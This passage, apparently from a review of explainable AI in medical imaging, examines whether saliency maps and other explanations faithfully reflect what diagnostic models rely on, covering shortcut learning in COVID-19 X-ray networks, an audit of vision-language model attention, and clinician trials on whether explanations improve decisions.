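Results for other kinds of scan are similar. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, studied glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for signs of it in photographs of the retina, where the cup, the hollow in the centre of the optic disc, may be enlarged. The researchers trained 20 networks, five of each of four designs, on 739 images and applied nine heatmap methods. They calculated how often each part of the image was the most important, rather than judging maps one at a time.

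The background and the sides of the disc nearest the nose and the temple most often ranked highest, with average likelihoods between about 15% and 28%. These rankings generally did not agree with medical criteria. The maps also differed between methods, although networks of the same design agreed to some extent. The networks classified the images reasonably well on all but one difficult dataset, so they must have used some informative part of the image, but the maps did not make clear which.

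*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports a worse result for Grad-CAM on a network that processes 3D scans. A radiologist rated 150 of the Grad-CAM maps, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which model had produced them. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and that none pointed to the core of the lesion.

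Eye tracking gave a more favourable result. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched their gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. This is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, but not that they faithfully show what the model relies on.

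### Three reasons for a poor match

When a heatmap misses the marked region, the model may have ignored the image or used the wrong region, or the heatmap may show incorrectly what the model used. Each possibility needs a separate test.

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the image | It always answers "yes" when asked about an enlarged heart | Remove the image and compare the answers |
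| The model uses the wrong region | It diagnoses pneumonia from a metal tag | Change the tag and the lungs separately and compare the scores |
| The map misreports the model | The model uses the lungs, but the map highlights a shoulder | Change each region and compare the effects with the map |

The failures can occur together, and comparing maps with experts' markings cannot show which ones have occurred. A good match does not rule them out. In the brain tumour study described earlier, overlap improved but faithfulness did not clearly improve.

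### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noted in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that all the training images of patients with COVID-19 came from one source and all the others from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis.

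They trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 COVID-19 images came from an online collection, mostly of figures cropped from scientific papers, and the 112,120 other images came from the US National Institutes of Health. They built a second dataset in which both groups of images came from the same region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the dataset used for training, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more. Simpler networks also did badly on the other dataset, and a gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease to a radiologist. Shortcuts were the most likely explanation, but the drop in AUC did not show which ones the networks used.

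The researchers used heatmaps to identify features the models might rely on. They made the heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added to published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these other features to assess COVID-19.

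However, a heatmap that highlights the diaphragm does not show why the network responded to that area. It might have responded to the patient's position, the angle of the X-ray or something else there. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained generative networks to make an X-ray from one group look as if it came from the other. These networks changed the lungs, as real signs of disease would require, but also the side markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers then usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis. They must have relied on something that the generative networks had changed, but this result does not show which of the changes mattered.

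Editing one feature at a time gave clearer evidence. In one pair of X-rays, the researchers swapped the side markers. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the patient without the disease, but fell only from more than 99.9% to about 99% for the patient with it. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, also raised the score much more than moving random patches did. But the estimated probability stayed below 1%, so the position of the shoulders alone would not have changed this diagnosis.

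The researchers used the heatmaps to decide where to look, and the edits established that the markers affected the score. Some shortcuts would be hard to find with either method. Networks can predict a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at a new hospital. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that used sex as a clue would keep part of its accuracy at the new one, so a test there could miss the shortcut. A heatmap would highlight areas of the X-ray without showing that the network was using them to infer sex.

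Janizek warned in an account of the study from the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that a system might appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many images. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that doctors rarely or never used such models to treat patients.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect their data, and the X-rays they examined contained the markers. An engineer who receives a finished network may have neither advantage. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that case. They used X-rays of hands, which a network sorted into five age groups, along with X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs.

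The researchers added one of three shortcuts to the training images for one class: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class. To count as "normal", a network had to switch fewer than 10% of the images for every shortcut and class.

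They then measured the similarity between heatmaps, with 1 meaning identical. The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag highlights only the tag. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, compared with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
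| Normal network's map of a tagged image, compared with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks' maps of an untagged image, compared with each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also fairly strongly when the network did not. With the plain gradient, the scores for the two networks were 0.65 and 0.56, so an engineer with only one map could easily raise a false alarm. The watermark experiment described earlier had a similar result.

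The bottom row represents the situation of an engineer who does not know about the tag and has only untagged images. No heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the only possible warning is that the rest of the map looks odd. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for both networks. The other three methods gave noticeably different maps, but this would not help the engineer much, because Arun and colleagues found differences of that size between two ordinary networks trained on the same data. The engineer would also have no normal network to compare with.

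None of the heatmap methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. TCAV, the concept-based method described earlier, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it can only test for concepts that someone has already thought of.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 ("definitely not" fit to recommend) to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers relied on a shortcut, and only some participants knew that shortcuts were possible. Among those who did not know, the median rating of the flawed classifiers was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps raised doubts but did not lead people to reject the classifiers. Knowing about possible shortcuts did not lower the rating with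 SmoothGrad. Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV results gave a median rating of 2. This part of the study did not use X-rays, and a radiologist might notice things on a scan that these participants would miss.

The 2022 paper *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same task and argues, more hopefully, that some may effectively detect unknown shortcuts. The two papers need not conflict, because explanations from flawed and sound networks could differ enough for a program with many examples of both to tell them apart, but not enough for an engineer with one network and no examples to notice.

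Heatmaps are more useful for checking a shortcut that is already suspected. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for an image that contains the suspected shortcut, and for the diagnosis that the shortcut favours. If the map highlights the tag, the next step should be an edit to the image like DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap, because a normal network can also highlight the tag.

### A 2026 audit of models that answer questions about X-rays

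Vision-language models take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. Their developers often present a map of the model's attention as an explanation of the answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) tested whether such maps show the evidence the answers are based on.

They examined three versions of MedGemma 4B, the model from their earlier study of inconsistent answers. One was the original, and they had trained the other two to answer reworded questions more consistently. This training changed only layers 15 to 19 in the "targeted" version and all 34 layers in the "full" version. They also tested LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, which specialise in chest X-rays, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. For comparison, they applied Grad-CAM to two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet121 and a ResNet50.

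| Dataset | Size of the test | Experts' markings |
|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 637 cases | Boxes |
| CheXlocalize | 643 samples, ten kinds of finding | Exact outlines |
| VinDr-CXR | 300 questions | Boxes |
| MIMIC-CXR | 98 questions, each in several wordings | None used |

### Boxes and outlines

The first test used the boxes in PadChest. For each X-ray, the researchers took the tenth of the image that the model attended to most and measured its overlap with the radiologist's box. They then repeated the measurement with boxes shifted, moved far away or resized at random. The original MedGemma scored 0.037 for the true box, lower than for any of the other three, which ranged from 0.042 to 0.052. Choosing different layers did not change the pattern.

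The second test used the outlines in CheXlocalize. No heatmap method put more than 22% of its total importance inside the outline for any of the vision-language models. Raw attention put at most 21.4% inside. Attention rollout put 7.3% inside, and its brightest point fell inside the outline in 0.3% of cases.

The DenseNet121 classifier put only 20.9% of its importance inside the outlines, which is under the 22% limit. Such a low share does not prove that a map is useless, because findings are often small and Grad-CAM maps are blurry. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore compared each map's score with its score after shuffling the maps and outlines. Both classifiers scored higher than the shuffled version on every measure, and the probability of such a result by chance was below 1 in 10,000. For example, the brightest point of the DenseNet121 map fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5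 percentage points more than after shuffling.

This result shows that the test can detect when a map depends on the disease's location, but it separates the two kinds of model less clearly than the paper suggests. For one version of MedGemma, a map that combined attention with gradients hit the outline in 39.7% of cases, 17.1 points more than after shuffling. Some of MedGemma's maps therefore contain information about where the disease is, so the argument against them depends more on the third test.

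### Hiding one patch at a time

In the third test, Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each PadChest X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. They covered one patch at a time with grey and measured how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then used rank correlation to compare the resulting map of 256 effects with the attention map. A correlation close to 1 would mean that the patches with more attention also had larger effects.

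| Model | Correlation | Attention inside the radiologist's box | Measured effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, targeted training | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, full training | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 by 8 grid) | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The correlations for MedGemma and Qwen3-VL are reliably negative but small. The maps are therefore closer to uninformative than to inverted, and swapping their colours would not correct them. On VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, between 0.053 and 0.061, so the sign depends on the dataset.

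For MedGemma, the measured effect was more concentrated in the radiologist's box than the attention was, so the map understated how much the model used that area. For Qwen3-VL, attention inside the box was instead much higher than the effect, and most of the evidence that changed the model's answers lay outside it. Its attention was almost uniform, so the 19.8% may mainly reflect the size of the boxes. A doctor who saw some attention on the right area could wrongly conclude that the answer depended on it.

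LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. A rank correlation depends on the order of the effects, not their size. Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and hiding each in turn changes the score by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The correlation is 1, although none of the patches matters to the answer. LLaVA-RAD's attention was weakly correlated with effects that were close to zero. Its main failure is that it barely used the image, and a more accurate heatmap would not fix that.

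Training MedGemma to answer more consistently did not align its attention with its evidence either. Of the three versions, the fully trained one changed its answers least when the researchers reworded the questions. But it also had the most negative correlation, and it gave the same answer without the image in up to 77.9% of cases.

Other heatmap methods had the same problem as raw attention. When the researchers ignored the direction of each effect and counted only its size, the correlations for the three versions of MedGemma were between −0.18 and −0.28 for attention rollout, attention combined with gradients, and integrated gradients. They were near zero for Winsor-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and RISE. Like the test, RISE works by hiding parts of the image, so its near-zero correlation is a reason for caution about the test itself. RISE's maps were almost uniform because the models hardly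 responded to random masks.

Covering one patch at a time can also miss redundant evidence, as it did in the example network. An enlarged heart, for instance, fills many patches, so the patch effects are an incomplete record of what the model used. The choice of grey is less important here than the choice of black was in the breast MRI study, because no other filling the researchers tried gave a positive correlation.

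Patch correlations for the classifiers would have been a useful check on this test, but the paper does not report any. In its insertion test, the DenseNet121 map scored 0.690 and a random order scored 0.666. The difference of 0.024 was statistically significant but no larger than the upper limit the paper gives for the vision-language models. The evidence that the classifiers' maps are better therefore comes mainly from the outlines.

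### A specialist model and the limits of the audit

Sadanandan and Behzadan could not access CheXagent's attention, so they tested its answers without a heatmap. They covered the area a radiologist had marked with a box, then a random area of the same size, and compared how much each change affected the model's preference for its answer. On VinDr-CXR, the effect was 0.568 larger for the marked area when they covered the areas with grey, and 0.692 larger when they blurred them. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. The model therefore relied on the marked areas in VinDr-CXR but not detectably in PadChest, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own scans.

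Sadanandan and Behzadan claim that people cannot reliably tell from one of these heatmaps whether a vision-language model used the right part of an X-ray. They do not claim that every explanation of such a model fails, that they have tried every heatmap method or that the two classifiers are better for patients. They note that a grid of 16 by 16 patches may miss small signs of disease.

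## Whether explanations improve clinical decisions and should be required

A heatmap that correctly shows what a model relied on helps a patient only if it leads a clinician to a better decision. To test whether explanations have this effect, several research groups have given clinicians AI advice with and without an explanation. The results also matter for policy, because some doctors, researchers and regulators want every diagnostic AI system to explain its outputs.

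The safety case for such a requirement has four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. When the model is wrong, a clinician can tell from the explanation.
3. The clinician then acts on this and rejects the advice.
4. No other safeguard protects patients as well.

The heatmap audits described earlier give good reason to doubt the first premise. The experiments with clinicians mostly test the second and third together, because researchers can't tell from a final diagnosis whether a clinician missed a warning or noticed it and followed the advice anyway.

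A rise in accuracy is weaker evidence for these two premises than it seems. If there are only two possible diagnoses, clinicians are right when they follow correct advice or reject wrong advice, so

accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × (1 − B)

where p is the share of cases in which the advice is correct, A is the share of correct advice that clinicians follow, and B is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

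Suppose the advice is correct in 80% of cases, and clinicians follow 85% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy is 76%, with 68% from following correct advice and 8% from rejecting wrong advice. If explanations make all advice more persuasive and raise both rates by 5 percentage points, accuracy rises to 79%, but clinicians also accept more of the model's mistakes, whereas the safety case for explanations requires them to accept fewer. At a hospital where the model is right only 40% of the time, the same explanations would lower accuracy from 58% to 57%.

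### Heatmaps from a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave some bad advice to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. These clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

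Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Of the 457 clinicians who completed at least one case, 231 were randomly assigned to see predictions alone and 226 to see heatmaps as well. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows how it changed with AI.

| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
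|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model reduced accuracy much more than the standard model improved it, and the heatmaps did not prevent this loss. The loss was 2.3 points smaller with heatmaps, but the confidence interval for this difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps could therefore have recovered none of the lost accuracy or more than half of it, but they are unlikely to have recovered all of it.

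The clinicians had a fair chance to notice the problem. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as these patients' low bone density. A clinician who understood the map could have asked what bone density had to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating, which suggests that the second premise failed. The participants treat hospital patients and do not specialize in reading X-rays, so radiologists might have done better.

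### What explanations add to plain advice

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare advice that includes it with the same advice without it. In the lung cancer study *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, twenty physicians predicted whether each patient's disease would be controlled. Their accuracy rose from 57% without support to 65% when they saw a model's prediction and its SHAP values. The study did not test the prediction alone, so all of the improvement could have come from the prediction.

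Two studies of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, made the more useful comparison. They are *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025). Participants had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The AI system named features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlined where it detected them. The 2024 version diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two such features, so it worked much like the concept bottlenecks described earlier.

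The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that participants identified correctly.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
| No AI | 66.2% | Not tested |
| Plain AI advice | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| AI advice with explanations | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Probability of such a difference by chance (last two rows) | 0.34 | 0.013 |
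| Participants who did better with explanations | 52 | 34 |
| Participants who did worse with explanations | 34 | 20 |

In the 2024 study, most of the benefit came from the advice, and explanations added only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. In the 2025 study, explanations added a statistically significant 2.8 points. Individual results were more similar across the two studies than these averages suggest. In both, about 45% of participants did better with explanations, and between a quarter and a third did worse.

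Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the larger gain in 2025. Their AI system had a higher balanced accuracy (86.5% compared with 81%). They showed participants only the explanation in which the system was most confident, whereas the earlier participants saw every explanation, including doubtful ones. The earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust for each image, which may have distracted them.

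The 2025 gain is small in practical terms. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, so each image accounted for 6.25 percentage points of accuracy, and the average gain was less than half an image. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part on site, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. This gain was similar but not statistically significant in so small a group.

The order of the tests is a bigger problem. Every dermatologist first saw the images with advice but no explanations, then saw the same images in the same order with explanations at least two weeks later. They could have improved through practice at the task or by trying harder the second time. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but practice and effort could improve results even if doctors recognised none of the images. A group that saw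 the advice without explanations twice would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

When the AI system was wrong, participants in the 2024 study agreed with it 63.0% of the time with plain advice and 67.9% of the time with explanations (B in the formula above). The increase was not significant, but the result does not suggest that explanations helped people catch mistakes, even though these explanations named their evidence in medical terms.

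Explanations had a similarly uncertain effect on treatment decisions. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients and compared the doses with those of three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with a suggested dose, and 0.89 with a suggested dose and an explanation. Here too, clinicians always saw the explanations last. Their error with explained suggestions was significantly lower than without AI, but not significantly lower than with suggestions alone. Clinicians with one to three years of experience benefited more than those with more experience.

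### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

A language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which a doctor may find easier to check than a coloured area. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from short descriptions and CT or MRI images, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups:

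- 24 had no AI support.
- 24 saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification.
- 23 saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The list of five had no clear benefit over working without AI.

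Part of the 7.2 points may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its diagnoses. It was right for 80% of patients when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. A statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct still favoured the reasoning (P = 0.016). When they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They note that this check excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

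Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 suggest something else:

| GPT-4's output | Plain diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five (first diagnosis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
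| Correct diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when shown the reasoning as when shown hardly any explanation. The reasoning helped them reject errors only compared with the list of five options, which seems to have made errors unusually persuasive. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list may stop doctors from considering other possibilities.

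The second row shows the clearest difference between reasoning and the plain diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors, 94.0% of radiologists' answers still matched the diagnosis. The radiologists may not have noticed the errors, or may have recognised the right diagnosis despite them. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made mistakes on different patients in each format, but the gain appears to come mainly from radiologists accepting more correct advice rather than catching more errors.

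This trial used an older model. With a newer system that is right more often, persuading doctors to accept its advice would help more on average, but the remaining errors could be harder to spot.

### Deliberately faulty explanations

If clinicians read explanations critically, a bad explanation should affect them differently from a good one. He and colleagues tested this with ten insulin patients. They left the suggested dose unchanged but shuffled the explanation, so that each item about the patient, such as a blood glucose reading, appeared beside the contribution of a different item. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense. The clinicians did not know that the explanations were faulty.

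The explanations helped less and in some cases did more harm than good, especially for less experienced clinicians. Their content therefore mattered, and the improvement with genuine explanations was probably not just due to seeing more text on the screen.

It is less clear whether the faulty explanations led to worse doses. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who noticed that the explanation was nonsense and kept the right dose could therefore score lower just for feeling less confident, which would be a sensible reaction. The test also changed only the explanation, whereas the safety argument for explanations is about faithful explanations of wrong advice.

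The genuine explanations raise a different concern. He and colleagues started from a method related to Shapley values and added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. In one example, the original explanation showed that a lower insulin dose combined with higher blood glucose reduced the next suggested dose, which makes no medical sense. After the constraint was added, the explanation showed that the combination increased the next dose. Experts then judged 74.3% of the items completely correct, up from 52.5%.

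The constraints changed the explanation but not the model that suggested the dose. If the original explanation was wrong about the model, the correction may have made it more faithful. But if the model did respond to that combination in the wrong direction, the correction hid a fault that a clinician needed to know about. Agreement with experts cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only how plausible the explanation is.

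### When clinicians ignore correct advice

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees looked for bleeding on head CT scans. Each reviewed 50 scans under three conditions: without AI, with a plain prediction, and with a prediction and markings on the scan. The AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases.

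*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* appears to be an earlier account of the same trial. It describes the same kind of participants, from ten countries, and the same number of head CT scans. Some participants in Germany also thought aloud or had their eye movements tracked.

Compared with no AI, correct advice with markings multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. For a doctor who is right on 80% of scans without AI, this would raise accuracy to about 88%. Yesil does not compare accuracy between marked and plain predictions, so the result does not show how much the markings added. It also does not cover cases where the advice was wrong. Participants rated marked predictions as slightly more useful than plain ones, but the markings did not save a significant amount of time.

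The trial's main finding was that rejecting correct advice reduced performance more than accepting wrong advice. This may partly reflect how often the advice was correct. Out of 50 scans, 40 would have correct advice and ten wrong advice. A doctor who rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 30% of the wrong advice would reject correct advice on four scans and accept wrong advice on three. With a less accurate model, accepting wrong advice would quickly become the larger problem.

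An explanation that makes doctors less hesitant could therefore improve care when a model is usually right. But it would not protect against bad models, and its benefit depends on when doctors see it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. People also relied more on the AI system if they saw explanations before forming their own view. The article suggests that having users commit to a first diagnosis might reduce over-reliance.

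Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to conflict with this finding. In that research, suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming an initial opinion, and had little effect afterwards. Both findings could be true, because early advice has more influence, which helps when it is right and does harm when it is wrong. The best timing may therefore depend on how accurate the model is at each hospital.

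### Trust and accuracy

Explanations affect clinicians' trust and confidence more consistently than their decisions. In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised participants' trust in the system by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but hardly changed their accuracy. In the insulin study, average confidence on a ten-point scale went from 7.18 without AI to 7.79 with a suggested dose and 8.49 with an explanation. Greater confidence is useful if it stops a doctor from ordering a needless test. But if doctors make as many mistakes as before, they will also be surer of those mistakes, and perhaps less likely to ask a colleague.

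Participants in the 2024 study also trusted the AI more when they agreed with its diagnosis, rating their trust at 7.55, compared with 4.80 when they disagreed. When both gave the same diagnosis, trust was slightly higher if the system also named the features that the clinician had picked earlier (correlation 0.09). People who trust a system because it confirms their own view are unlikely to notice mistakes that they share with it.

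Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Methods that assign importance to parts of the input, such as heatmaps, more often improved clinicians' perceptions, but their effects on decisions and over-reliance were less clear. In several studies, methods that show similar past cases or name medical concepts were associated with improvements in both perceptions and objective measures. This is the review's best support for preferring named findings to heatmaps, but it is an association across studies that differed in many other ways.

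The evidence is also thin. Ud Din and colleagues call it "methodologically fragile", and they rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. By that standard, the insulin study, which had eight, would have a high risk of bias. They also excluded 90 articles after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

Some studies measure only whether clinicians accept AI systems. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists used a simulated AI system to help them assess how far lung cancer had spread. All three types of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system, and they considered explanations useful for confirming or challenging its advice. To test whether radiologists would challenge the advice when it was wrong, a study would have to include known errors and count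 how many they rejected.

### The dispute over requiring explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, that medicine has long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. He considered good evidence that a treatment works more important than knowing why it does. By this reasoning, an accurate diagnostic model needs careful testing but not necessarily an explanation. Ghassemi and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2021. As Chanda and colleagues summarise their argument, thorough validation inside and outside the original setting can address worries about reliability without the problems that explanations introduce.

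One weakness in London's comparison is that a pill has the same contents at every hospital, while a network's input varies with the scanner, the technicians' habits and the mix of patients. A model that works at one hospital may therefore fail at the next. This is a stronger argument for repeated testing than for explanations, because a hospital can discover that a model fails on its patients without knowing why.

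Chanda and colleagues agree that validation is important but think that clinicians also need a justified basis for trust. They blame much of the trouble with current methods on the "interpretability gap". A heatmap shows where the important area is, but the doctor has to guess why it is important. If the map highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the model used it, but the model may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same place. Chanda and colleagues try to close the gap by naming the feature, whereas Rudin would avoid explaining opaque models afterwards.

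Their own results show that this defence is incomplete. The named features increased trust but did not detectably improve accuracy, and agreement with wrong advice did not fall. The added trust is justified only if it rose more for correct advice than for wrong advice, and the reported figures do not show that it did. The 2025 result is more encouraging about accuracy, but it did not control for repetition, so it is a weak basis for requiring explanations by law.

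Defenders can also argue that explanations serve purposes other than accuracy. A patient may have a right to know why a hospital recommended surgery, and a doctor who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to approve a number that comes without reasons. Trials of accuracy cannot settle whether these claims are right. But the claims do depend on the first premise, because a patient who is given a plausible but false reason is worse informed than one who is told that the reason is unknown.

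### Validation, uncertainty estimates and monitoring

The example network described earlier shows how the alternatives differ. Suppose a hospital that puts a marker on every scan starts using the network, and 10% of its patients have the disease. The network outputs 1 for every patient.

| Safeguard | Result in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| External validation (testing on patients from a new hospital before use) | A test on 200 typical patients gives 180 false alarms | It can miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals |
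| Uncertainty estimate based on the output | No warning, because the output for a marker is the same as for a lesion | A model can be confidently wrong |
| Monitoring (checking results during use) | The share of positive results is 100%, ten times the expected rate | Some patients receive wrong results before anyone reacts |
| Faithful heatmap | Highlights the marker on the scans of healthy patients | A clinician has to understand it and reject the advice |

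Validation has a good record of catching the failures that worry people most. Testing on data from elsewhere was enough to show that the COVID-19 networks described earlier were unsafe to use at a new hospital. But validation misses shortcuts that are present in both hospitals' data, and it measures only average performance. If a model fails only for the one patient in 500 with an unusual implant, the average will hardly change, and a warning about that patient would be more useful.

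An uncertainty estimate can provide such a warning. In the lymphoma study described earlier, the diagnoses that the system rated as confident were much more accurate than those it rated as challenging. Surgeons also seem to like uncertainty estimates. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery on which a computer had outlined the anatomy. They added five kinds of information in turn and asked the surgeons to rate each on a five-point scale. A map of the system's certainty scored 4.18 and a certainty percentage 4.08, while a heatmap of important regions came last with 3.62. When the surgeons ranked the displays, they did not place the heatmap significantly above having no extra information. However, the researchers drew the displays by hand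 and measured surgeons' opinions of them rather than their effect on decisions.

Clinicians may not act on a warning that the system is uncertain. In the 2024 melanoma study, participants saw the system's certainty along with its explanations, and their average trust was 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain. Their confidence in their own diagnosis was slightly lower when the system was uncertain, at 7.69 compared with 7.82. Like a heatmap, an uncertainty estimate protects the patient only if someone acts on it. A hospital could avoid relying on the clinician's reaction by withholding uncertain predictions or automatically sending those cases to a second reader.

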